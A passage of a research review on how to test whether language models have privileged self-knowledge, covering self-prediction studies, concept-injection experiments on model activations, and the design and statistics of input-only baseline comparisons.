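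Blandfort and Pawar use other models' average behavior to separate shared from model-specific behavior, and they don't require self-predictions to beat that average. Suppose 90% of the reliable variation in some behavior is shared and 10% is specific to one model, roughly as in the test of choosing wrong answers for points. Without noise, a model that perfectly predicted its own specific variation but none of the shared variation would score about 0.32 (the square root of 0.10), while the average of the other models would score about 0.95. The model would score far lower despite having exactly the self-knowledge that the test is meant to detect. The average also uses real measurements from the test conditions, which the model never sees.

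A better test is whether a model's self-prediction adds anything to the other models' average. Predictions from a description added nothing detectable (partial correlation 0.04, 95% interval −0.06 to 0.14). Predictions from the exact items added a little (0.12, interval 0.05 to 0.20), mostly on demographic bias and sycophancy. This gain may not be self-knowledge, because a careful reader of the items could notice things that the average misses. If the goal is only the best forecast, 0.53 is still the score to compare against.

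Training models to predict single replies did not help them describe their general tendencies. Llama improved greatly on single replies, but the correlation for its self-descriptions only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes its next reply as it reads a prompt, so training can teach it to report something already present in its activations, but that it never computes its average behavior over hundreds of situations in one place. They haven't tested this hypothesis with probes.

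Training can also make a model's behavior easier to predict without self-knowledge. Training Llama on its own rates improved its self-descriptions on the demographic bias test by 0.22, but it also improved the prediction from other models' average behavior by 0.13, because Llama had become more like the other models. An input-only baseline therefore needs to be retrained on the model's new behavior after any fine-tuning.

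### Preferences that common sense cannot guess

General knowledge of AI assistants doesn't help predict a model's choices if researchers have given it arbitrary preferences. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. For example, Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. Each kind of item had five attributes, such as a condo's size and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights.

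The researchers used new choices to estimate the models' actual weights, which correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reports correlated 0.54 with the actual weights for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models, which had not been trained on the choices, received the same prompts, and their answers correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with those weights. They are a good input-only baseline here, and their low correlations show that the prompts did not reveal the weights.

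The fine-tuned models must therefore have stored information about their preferences in a form they could report. This falls short of privileged access, because an outsider who studied the same 5,000 choices could also estimate the weights. GPT-4o mini could serve as that outsider for GPT-4o, since both learned from identical choices. Researchers could check whether GPT-4o's reports fit its own weights better than GPT-4o mini's, though the difference might be small because both models came close to the intended weights. Plunkett and colleagues also note that they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Learning to choose like Macbeth may have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences as a side effect.

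Training the models on correct reports for half the characters raised their accuracy on the other half. The correlations reached 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the best result the researchers cite for people, about 0.80. The training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the models had not learned from examples, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. But these preferences weren't random. Anyone can guess that most characters would like a bigger condo, so this result, unlike the first, needs to be compared with an outside observer's predictions.

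### Self-prediction without training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found a self-advantage in models that had received no fine-tuning for the purpose. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- The model predicts a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of its reply to a prompt.
- It predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length.
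- It sees one of its replies and picks the question that produced it from five versions with nearly the same meaning.
- It writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word.

Models generally predicted their own behavior better than their peers predicted it (p = 0.021). This suggests that the self-advantage doesn't depend on special training. But the peers had no record of the model's behavior to learn from, so they were weaker observers than Binder and colleagues' M2. A model and its peer may also differ in many ways unrelated to self-knowledge, as Song, Hu and Mahowald argued.

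The clue task reveals less than the ethical dilemmas. All the models scored above 90% on the clues, which leaves little room for differences, and a copy of the model could do well just by making the same word associations. For the dilemmas, the researchers also recorded the model's immediate choice. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its eventual choices than its immediate choices were, so it wasn't just reporting its first reaction. But another capable model might also predict where careful reasoning would lead.

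### Explanations that follow changes in behavior

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used an observer almost identical to the tested model. They trained Qwen3 8B on the same kind of hint question that Belinda Li and colleagues had used. They took the correct explanations from Qwen's behavior before training and penalized changes in that behavior during training, but it still shifted somewhat.

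The trained model's explanations matched its new behavior about 88% of the time and its old behavior 78.5% of the time, although it had trained only on explanations of the old behavior. The same thing happened when the model judged people's conduct in Reddit stories and when it decided whether to refuse requests. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behavior better than the new.

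The new behavior might have been easier to predict. To check, Guo and colleagues took a fresh copy of the original Qwen and trained it on the first model's new behavior and the matching explanations. The copy predicted the first model correctly 78.5% of the time, almost 10 percentage points less than the first model predicted itself. This is a stricter comparison than Llama against GPT-4o, because the two models started with the same weights and the copy had up-to-date training data.

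Part of the gap may again come from the observer's own behavior. The copy's behavior also shifted during training, and its explanations matched its own behavior better than the behavior of the model it was trained to explain. A text classifier would not have this problem, though it might be too weak to identify which questions Qwen can answer without a hint.

Another experiment used questions full of invented words, which have no correct answer. The researchers trained a model to answer some of these while it learned to explain its behavior on ordinary questions. It then explained its answers to the invented questions correctly 90.5% of the time, without having seen any explanations for them. On new invented questions that were not used in training, it was right 79.8% of the time. Its answers to these new questions were close to random, so they should be very hard for an outsider to predict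 from the text. A model without the extra training predicted them at chance.

This may be the best evidence of privileged access in any of these studies, but it needs one more control, a classifier trained on the model's answers. Seemingly random answers can follow a simple pattern, such as a preference for option B, which the classifier could learn.

Self-simulation could account for all of these results. When the researchers copied activations from one question to another, changes in the model's answer and changes in its explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The model trained with the penalty apparently used much the same computation to answer a question and to explain its answer. That would make its explanations useful, because they would stay accurate as its behavior changed, but the shared computation isn't evidence that the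 model represents its own states.

### Whether explanations help an observer

Even if a model has no privileged access, its explanation can be useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do on a new input. As in conditional probing, the explanation's value is measured only by how much it improves predictions over those made from the new input alone.

Suppose a model refuses a request about lock-picking and explains that the user gave no reason for wanting the information. An observer then predicts the model's responses to 100 variations of the request, some of which include a reason. The observer gets 70 right from the requests alone and 82 with the explanation, so the explanation adds 12 points. If an explanation written by a different model raises the score to 80, only 2 of the 12 points depend on the model having explained itself. The other 10 come from having a sensible account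 of why a chatbot might refuse.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), whose work Guo and colleagues cite, conclude in *A positive case for faithfulness* that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behavior. Plunkett and colleagues' reports would also suit this test, because an observer could use the reported weights to predict which condo the model will choose. With random weights, an observer without the reports would be right about 50% of the time, and common sense could not explain any improvement with them.

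## Detecting changes made inside the model

When researchers alter a model's activations and ask whether it noticed, the prompt is the same on altered and unaltered trials, so an input-only baseline can only score at chance. A model that scores higher passes the control, but it may not have noticed the change. For example, if the added vector simply makes the word "yes" more likely, the model could say "yes" on the altered trials and "no" on the others, and get a perfect score without noticing anything. Researchers therefore have to test such explanations one by one.

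### Concept injection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) introduced the best-known test of this kind, using Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations. He added the vector in some trials, and in every trial he asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

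The model succeeded if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the injected word, then named the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 did this on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. With 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, but that is far below 20%.

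In one example, the vector came from text written in capital letters. Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought about loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything odd, so it could not have inferred this from its own reply.

The result depended heavily on the setup. Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 reported only 9 of 100. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the injected concept.

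### A push toward "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which Claude normally answers "no". The share of "yes" answers did not rise.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, got a different result with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a vector while the model read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. They measured its answer in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities:

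preference for "yes" = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

Any rise in the preference for "yes" on the detection question counted as a detection. By that standard, accuracy reached 97.3% for the strongest injections at the earliest layer. But the same injections raised the preference for "yes" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average.

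The apparent detections were therefore only a general push toward "yes". Most of them may not have been "yes" answers. The preference was −3.96 without an injection, so a rise of 3.19 would still leave the model favoring "no".

A push toward "yes" can't help a model locate a change. When Hahami and colleagues listed ten sentences and injected a vector into one of them, Llama picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy. Both results held only for injections in early layers. Even so, the model had usable information about the injections that the yes/no question had not revealed. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also finds the yes/no question unreliable in small models, but says that much larger ones, such as Claude Opus 4, may not have this problem.

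Results from large open models are mixed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They found that this did little to push the models toward answering "yes" to plain factual questions. They then kept the story about injected thoughts but changed the question. Under one injection setting, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to detect a feeling of having hands. It also agreed in 16.3% of its coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

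At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At other layers, it reported its own injections more often than it made any of these false claims. Qwen therefore seems to have some sensitivity to injections even after accounting for the push toward making such claims, but only at certain layers.

### Noticing a change without identifying it

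Lederman and Mahowald also argue that the models detect an injection and name the concept in different ways. Qwen reported an injection 53.9% of the time at its best layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. For Llama, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. These figures exclude garbled replies, which strong injections often caused. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

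Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept, 74.8% were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. A model with a vague sense of the concept should make related mistakes instead, such as saying "sea" for "oceans". Claude may have a similar default. Lindsey found that a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals sometimes reported injections that had not happened, and the words it named most often were "apple" and "elephant".

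The researchers then stopped the injection at the end of the prompt instead of continuing it while Qwen wrote. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Consistent with this, wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came as late as 43 words in, depending on the layer.

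This is probably because a continuing injection gradually pushes the model to write about the concept until the right word appears. Anyone reading the reply could then name the concept too, so a correct name is poor evidence of self-knowledge. This objection does not apply to detecting the injection. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models introspect, but only enough to notice that something is unusual. They compare the models' guesses to the plausible but mistaken explanations that Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave for their own judgments.

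### Injected thoughts and strange prompts

Singh and colleagues question whether even the detection concerns the model's internal states. In Lindsey's test, the model is in an unusual state on every trial with an injection, so a model that detected only the unusual state would get the same score as one that detected the injection.

To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition. The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept, but the researchers do not change its activations. When the only choices were an injected thought or no change, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected many real injections and rarely raised false alarms on ordinary prompts. But they also often labeled the gaslight trials as injections.

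That mistake is understandable, since neither choice describes a manipulative prompt. The researchers therefore ran another version with a third choice, "textual manipulation". Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also did fairly well with two choices and failed with three.

An input-only baseline is useful again here because the prompts now differ. A classifier that only counts words could recognize every gaslight prompt but would have to guess between the other two conditions. With equal numbers of prompts in all three conditions, it would be right two thirds of the time. Llama was right about one third of the time, so it failed even at the part of the task that required only reading the prompt. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what it can detect in its activations.

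Singh and colleagues conclude only that success with two choices can't show that models introspect, not that models are unable to. They also accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* goes further and counts noticing an internal anomaly as introspection if the model's report meets Lindsey's functional definition.

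The dispute is partly about definitions, but it matters to anyone who wants models to report tampering. A model that can't distinguish an injection from a strange prompt would raise false alarms whenever a user wrote something odd. Lindsey's false-alarm rate of zero came from trials with an ordinary prompt, so it doesn't rule out this problem.

### True reports by another route

An intervention can cause a model to give a true report without the report depending on the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Suppose researchers train a model to take risks, and it then describes itself as a risk-taker. The training may have taught it the behavior and the description separately. If something later made the model cautious, it might still call itself a risk-taker.

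Morris and Plunkett argued that Lindsey's test avoids this problem for detecting an injection, though not for naming the injected concept. A vector for capital letters is unrelated to the idea of receiving an injection, so they saw no way for it to make a model report an injection except through the model's altered state.

A reader of Morris and Plunkett's post objected that a vector for "ocean" might lead a model to say "yes" because that is a natural way to start talking about oceans. The model would be like a playwright who will win a bet if he can work the word "aardvark" into a play about a brain-stimulation experiment. When the scientist in the play asks the test subject whether he feels anything, the playwright has him say yes so that he can go on to describe an aardvark. Morris and Plunkett added a note to their post acknowledging the objection.

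Lindsey tested this by telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It could now talk about oceans after saying "no", but the detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials. The reader called this decent evidence but thought a subtler route was still possible. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a prompt that rewarded detection but penalized any mention of a concept. The models they tested still detected some injections and raised no false alarms.

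Qwen's mention of apples is also hard to reconcile with the playwright story, because a model that said "yes" in order to talk about oceans should then have talked about them.

According to Rubin and colleagues, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that models can report an internal signal accurately by relying on other information that correlates with it (causal bypassing), and that training the models on interventions reduced this reliance. This makes sense if the interventions change the signal without changing everything that normally accompanies it, because the other cues then stop predicting the right answer.

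Researchers can also look for a common cause inside the model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* repeats Plunkett and colleagues' experiment using Qwen3 32B. The model was trained to choose on behalf of fictional characters with random preferences, and it learned to follow those preferences before it could describe them accurately. Partway through training, its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions of those preferences correlated only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

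The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a new character. One model in each pair started from the early stage of training and the other from the later stage. They estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to the model's choices and to its descriptions of itself. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the models that described themselves accurately and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns. This suggests that accurate descriptions shared a cause with the choices. But all the accurate models had started from the later stage, so the measure may partly reflect some other difference between the two stages.

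### Observers that read the output

An injection can garble a model's writing in ways any reader could notice, so the outside observer has to see the model's output as well as the prompt.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* describes a test with such an observer. Emilio Ferrara gave open models ordinary benchmark questions, altered part of their internal computation, and asked whether anything had changed. In some trials the model answered the benchmark question first. He compared its report with three controls:

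- In sham trials, he asked the same question without altering anything.
- In matched trials, he altered the activations in a random direction, aiming for the same amount of disruption to the model's output.
- A separate, unaltered copy of the model read the visible text and judged whether anything had changed.

When the model has not written anything yet, this last control is just an input-only baseline.

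Across 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials, the models' reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007, which is practically chance. An equivalence test put any real effect below 0.15 percentage points. To check that the method could detect accurate reports, Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to report alterations. The fine-tuned model correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials, even though the alterations used directions it had not seen in training.

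The untrained models did have the information, since a linear probe distinguished altered from sham activations 95.8% of the time in one model and 75.0% in another. Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same yes/no answer, but its stated confidence was lower when its activations had been altered, and it separated altered from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.647. Because a constant answer always gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, the very tight limit on the effect partly reflects answers that never changed.

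Ferrara planned to use whichever of three observers did best: a copy of the tested model, a stronger model, or a classifier trained on examples of the output. He ran only the copy, which is probably the weakest of the three. The negative result still holds, because no model beat even that observer. But a model that did beat the copy would still have to be tested against the other two. The tested models were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, so the result doesn't contradict Lindsey's findings about Claude.

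A follow-up, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injected a state representing pain. The injection changed the model's behavior, and the state was still detectable in the activations where the answer formed. The model could be trained to name the state without error, but without that training it reported the state no more often than in matched controls, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

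Models can be trained to report injected concepts, but the training may create this ability rather than reveal an existing one. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on this task, and the model did almost as well on concepts that were not in its training data. The paper notes that this result doesn't establish that the model represents its own states.

### Changes that a probe can find

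Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe on OLMo 3 32B's activations, and it could pick out the one altered sentence among nine long before the model could report it. The table compares the accuracy of the two at that early stage and in the finished model. Guessing would give 11.1%.

| Stage of training | Layer of injection | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
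| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

The first row comes from a point less than 0.2% of the way through the main stage of pretraining. The probe had the advantage of training on 288 labeled examples, while the model received none. The last row shows that a single test can mislead, because the same finished model looks good or poor at the task depending on where the researchers inject the vector.

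Even before training, when the model's weights were random, a probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time. In another experiment with random networks, the researchers asked no question and added 256 tokens of unrelated text after the sentences. A probe on the activations at the end of that text was right 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.9% without an injection.

An injection therefore leaves a trace that spreads through the network whether or not the network has learned anything. The injected vectors were also large, up to eight times the size of a typical activation. Rubin and colleagues estimate that the injection behind Hahami and colleagues' 88% was about twice the typical size. A model that locates such a change may be detecting a very obvious trace, so its success is weak evidence that it could report the subtler processes behind an ordinary answer.

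### How models detect an injection

Macar and colleagues provide the best positive evidence, because they studied how detection works as well as how often it happens. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts. The model raised no false alarms with several differently worded prompts, including one that instructed it to be conservative. It did raise some when the prompt hinted at what an injection might feel like or didn't mention injections.

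The ability appeared only after pretraining. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, false alarms fell to almost zero after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favor the better one. When the researchers repeated this training with the preferences shuffled, the model could barely tell trials with an injection from control trials.

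They also tested whether detection was just a push toward "yes" along one direction in the activations. If a model said "yes" whenever an injected vector v pointed far enough in some direction w, then reversing the vector should stop it, because

w · (−v) = −(w · v)

If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of v and −v could trigger it. The researchers made vectors from the difference between two concepts and injected each vector and its negative. For concepts that Gemma detected easily, both triggered a detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs. A single direction can't explain this on its own, though it may contribute.

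They then traced the process through the model. Features they call evidence carriers, in the layers just after the injection, respond to many different changes and suppress a later group of features called gates. When the gates aren't suppressed, they make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends mostly on other, later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of the two abilities.

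Ordinary tests may understate what models can detect, because training may teach models to deny having thoughts. When researchers removed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without increasing false alarms.

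A general shift toward answering "yes" is therefore an unlikely explanation for Gemma's reports. It is still unclear whether the model represents its own states, because the evidence carriers might only react to the injection.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found a similar division of labor with a stricter test. Macar and colleagues relied on another model to judge the replies and on a trained approximation of parts of Gemma. This study instead gave three smaller models ten labeled positions in a text and asked which one, if any, had been altered. Only the first token of the answer counted, so the models could not use their own replies as evidence. They located between 44% and 66% of injections on average, and random vectors of the same size did not produce this effect. The study used only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so these rates would probably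 be lower for concepts in general.

The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. One group affects whether the model reports a change, and the other affects which position it names. When they reset the first group to its normal state, the models reported fewer changes, even though the second group still carried the location. Whether a model reports a change therefore depends on more than the location signal.

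## Designing, scoring and reporting the control

Researchers who test whether a model can predict its own errors, refusals or other behavior have to build an input-only baseline. Small choices about labels, training data and scoring can determine whether the model seems to beat that baseline.

### Defining the test

"Whether the model refuses" is too vague to serve as a label, because a model might refuse a request in one run and answer it in the next, or refuse only under a certain system prompt. A usable label would be whether the model refuses in at least six of ten runs, with a stated system prompt, temperature and grader.

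Researchers should also write down what each predictor receives. If the model reads the full request before predicting its response, the baseline should too. If the model gets only a description, such as "requests about lock-picking", a baseline that reads the requests has better information, so its higher score is weak evidence about self-knowledge. If the model reports on itself after replying, the baseline needs the reply as well.

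### A ladder of baselines

The table lists the baselines roughly in order of the resources they require, from least to most. All of them learn from a record of the tested model's past behavior, though the majority-class baseline learns only which label is more common.

| Baseline | What it uses | Explanation that becomes unlikely if the self-report clearly does better |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | How common each label is | The model always gives the more common answer |
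| Length and word counts | The prompt's length and vocabulary | The model reacts to telltale words, such as "malware" |
| Sentence embedding | A vector that summarizes the prompt's meaning | The model recognizes the topic or the type of question |
| Layer-0 embeddings | The tested model's own vectors for the words, before it processes context | The model relies on properties of single words, such as how rare a name is |
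| Another model's hidden states | What a different model computes as it reads the prompt | The model relies on general knowledge, or on what most models find hard |
| Fine-tuned model of similar size | Everything that a capable reader can learn from the prompts and the record | The model knows its habits only as well as an outsider who studied them |

It makes sense to start at the top of the table. If the self-report can't beat word counts, there is little reason to fine-tune another language model. A claim of privileged access, however, should hold up against all six baselines, because a baseline that takes more resources to run isn't always stronger. Averaged layer-0 embeddings lose the word order that a sentence embedding can keep, and a fine-tuned model's own tendencies can distort its predictions.

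Ashuach and colleagues used two of these baselines in their study of correctness. They trained probes on other chat models and on an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, which turns text into vectors and doesn't answer questions. On the full test sets, probes on the tested models' own hidden states predicted correctness only slightly better than probes on the embedding model for factual questions, and no better for mathematics.

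Researchers who want to report only the best baseline should choose it on separate development data. Choosing it by test score would make the baseline look better than it is, because the highest of several scores is partly due to luck.

### Keeping the comparison fair

The simplest rule is to give the baseline and the model the same labeled examples, as Singh and colleagues did when they trained each layer-0 probe on as many sentences as the model had in its prompt. Both should also be tuned equally. Researchers often try many settings for a classifier but only one wording of the question for the model, and the wording can greatly affect the result. In *Latent Introspection*, giving a model accurate information about how AI introspection might work raised its sensitivity to injected concepts from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

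For each prediction method, Blandfort and Pawar tried several configurations on development data, fixed the best one, and scored it once on a held-out test set. They also varied the form of the question. The correlation between models' predictions and their actual behavior was 0.04 when models estimated a rate and 0.22 when they chose which of two situations would produce more of a behavior. The separate test set was also useful. On the development data, models' small advantage in predicting themselves came mostly from two evaluations, but on the test data the advantage in those two was −0.11 and 0.03.

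Rubin and colleagues kept all trials based on the same passage together when they split their data, to stop a classifier from memorizing near copies of the test prompts. Researchers studying refusals would keep paraphrases together, along with requests built from the same template.

Splitting by topic is a stricter version of this, but it can mislead in the other direction. If the training data has no requests about medicine, a classifier will probably do badly on them, while an untrained self-report is unaffected. The model's advantage on medicine might then reflect only the classifier's lack of relevant examples. It is best to report both splits, because the ordinary one shows how much the prompts explain when the classifier has been trained on similar cases, and the topic split shows how much of that carries over to new subjects.

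The experiment also needs a case in which the model is known to have the information and to report it. Otherwise, a failure to find self-knowledge could mean that the test is too insensitive to detect it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* used a model fine-tuned to report alterations, and experiments on preferences could use random decision weights like Plunkett and colleagues'. Detecting self-knowledge in a perfect reporter shows only that the method can detect a very strong effect, so researchers should make the reports less accurate. If they replaced nine in ten reports with coin flips, the expected accuracy would be 55% on a balanced test, and they could see how often their analysis detected the weaker effect.

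Studies also need a test case with nothing to detect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* retrained its probes 200 times on shuffled labels and scored them on 48 items. About one in twenty scored at least 12.5 points above chance by luck alone. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check that compares two samples from the same model, so any apparent difference must be noise.

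### Scoring the difference

Suppose a model and a baseline each predict whether the model will refuse 1,000 requests. The model's self-reports are right 84% of the time and the baseline is right 81% of the time. Because both predicted the same requests, researchers can count how often each was right when the other was wrong:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report right | 750 | 90 | 840 |
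| Self-report wrong | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

The 850 requests on which both were right or both were wrong don't help to decide which is better. The comparison depends on the other 150. If b is the number that only the self-report got right, c is the number that only the baseline got right, and n is the number of requests, then:

difference = (b − c) / n = (90 − 60) / 1,000 = 3.0 points

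standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 1.22 points

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.6 to 5.4 points. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired results like these, asks whether a split of 90 to 60 could easily arise if each disagreement were equally likely to favor either side:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 30 / √150 = 2.45

A z beyond 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level, so the self-report's advantage is probably real, though it could be very small. Ignoring the pairing would give an interval of about −0.3 to 6.3 points, which includes zero. Across 40 comparisons, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many items as the standard unpaired formula called for.

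With only 200 requests and the same proportions, the split would be 18 to 12 and z would be about 1.1, so the 3-point advantage could easily be due to chance. With fewer than 25 disagreements, the formula for z becomes unreliable, so researchers normally calculate the exact probability of the split instead, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) does.

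Researchers can work out in advance how many requests they need. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that this depends on the size of the true difference and on how often the two predictors agree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the smallest true difference that a study would find significant 80% of the time:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(share of disagreements / n)

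If the predictors disagree on 15% of requests, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.4 points with 1,000 requests, or 7.7 points with 200. Detecting a 3-point advantage with the same probability would take about 1,300 requests. If the predictors disagreed on only 5% of requests, 1,000 would be enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

These calculations assume that the requests are independent. If the 1,000 requests are really 200, each in five wordings, and both predictors treat all five wordings alike, there are only 200 independent items and z falls from 2.45 to 1.1. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole groups of paraphrases when they estimate the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same item.

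The interval also treats the baseline as fixed. A classifier trained on a different batch of examples might have scored 79% or 83%, so researchers should retrain it several times and report how much the difference varies.

Researchers can estimate a 95% interval for the difference in AUROC by resampling. They draw 1,000 requests at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference between the two AUROCs on that sample. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Both predictors should be scored on the same sample because a sample with many easy requests raises both AUROCs, and this shared variation partly cancels in the difference. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.015 and the two have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference is about 0.013, compared with 0.021 if they were independent.

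AUROC is unfair to a model that can only answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it will refuse. Suppose the model refuses half the requests and correctly predicts 84% of its refusals and 84% of its answers. Its AUROC is 0.84. A baseline that is right only 81% of the time would have an AUROC of about 0.89 if it gave graded scores that followed bell curves of equal width for refusals and answers. Researchers should therefore ask the model for a probability, or use the probability it gives to the word "yes".

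### Claims of no advantage

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior. Each learned from data about itself and, separately, from data about the other. The other model predicted a model's behavior as well as the model itself did, and the paper reported no evidence of privileged access. This is a weaker claim than saying that self-prediction has no advantage. In the example with 200 requests, the 95% interval for the advantage runs from about −2.4 to 8.4 points, so the advantage isn't statistically significant but could still be large.

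A claim of no advantage needs an equivalence test. Researchers decide beforehand what size of advantage would matter, say 2 points, and then test whether the data rule out anything that large. Suppose the self-report alone is right on 76 of 1,000 requests and the baseline alone on 74. The observed advantage is only 0.2 points, but the upper limit is

0.2 + 1.645 × 1.22 = 2.2 points

so an advantage of 2 points remains possible. (The multiplier is 1.645 because this test concerns only one direction.) If the two were truly equal and disagreed on 15% of requests, it would take about 2,300 requests to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point advantage. A full equivalence test also checks the other direction, to rule out a 2-point advantage for the baseline.

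*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* instead reported the smallest margin above chance that its data could rule out at the 5% level, which was 0.11 percentage points of AUROC. This limit covers only sampling error, which mattered far less than one scoring choice. The main analysis dropped the models' unreadable replies. Counting them as no evidence of a change moved d′, another measure of discrimination, from 0.0039 to −0.1217, where 0 is chance.

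### Objections to a standard rule

One objection to requiring an input-only baseline for every claim of self-knowledge is that the comparison is unequal. The classifier is trained on hundreds of labeled examples, while the model often has to answer without any, as in Rubin and colleagues' experiment. A model might have good private information and still score poorly because it hasn't been shown where the researchers drew the line between the labels.

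The baseline learns from labeled examples and the self-report doesn't, but researchers can partly correct for this by adjusting the self-reports on the same training data. If a model predicts refusal too often, they can use those examples to set a better threshold before scoring its predictions. They can also vary how many examples the baseline gets. Suppose an untrained self-report scores 84%, and the baseline scores 65% after 30 examples, 76% after 300 and 84% after 3,000. The self-report then matches a baseline trained on about 3,000 labeled examples, which makes it valuable to anyone who can't collect that many. Whether it shows privileged access depends on how many examples the definition allows an outsider.

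A tie between the model and the input-only baseline can also hide real self-knowledge. The model might detect internally that it is about to refuse requests that also contain obvious words such as "malware". The baseline could predict the refusals from those words, so the two scores would match even if the model had ignored them. Ashuach and colleagues looked for hidden self-knowledge in questions on which models disagreed, though choosing questions this way can put the external probes at a disadvantage.

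A better first step is to test, with conditional probing, whether the self-report adds usable information beyond what the prompt provides. In the example with 1,000 requests, at least one of the two predictors was right on 900, so a classifier that always picked the correct predictor when there was one would score 90%. Real combinations usually score well below that. When Blandfort and Pawar combined models' self-predictions with other models' average behavior, the combination did about as well as the better of the two on each evaluation.

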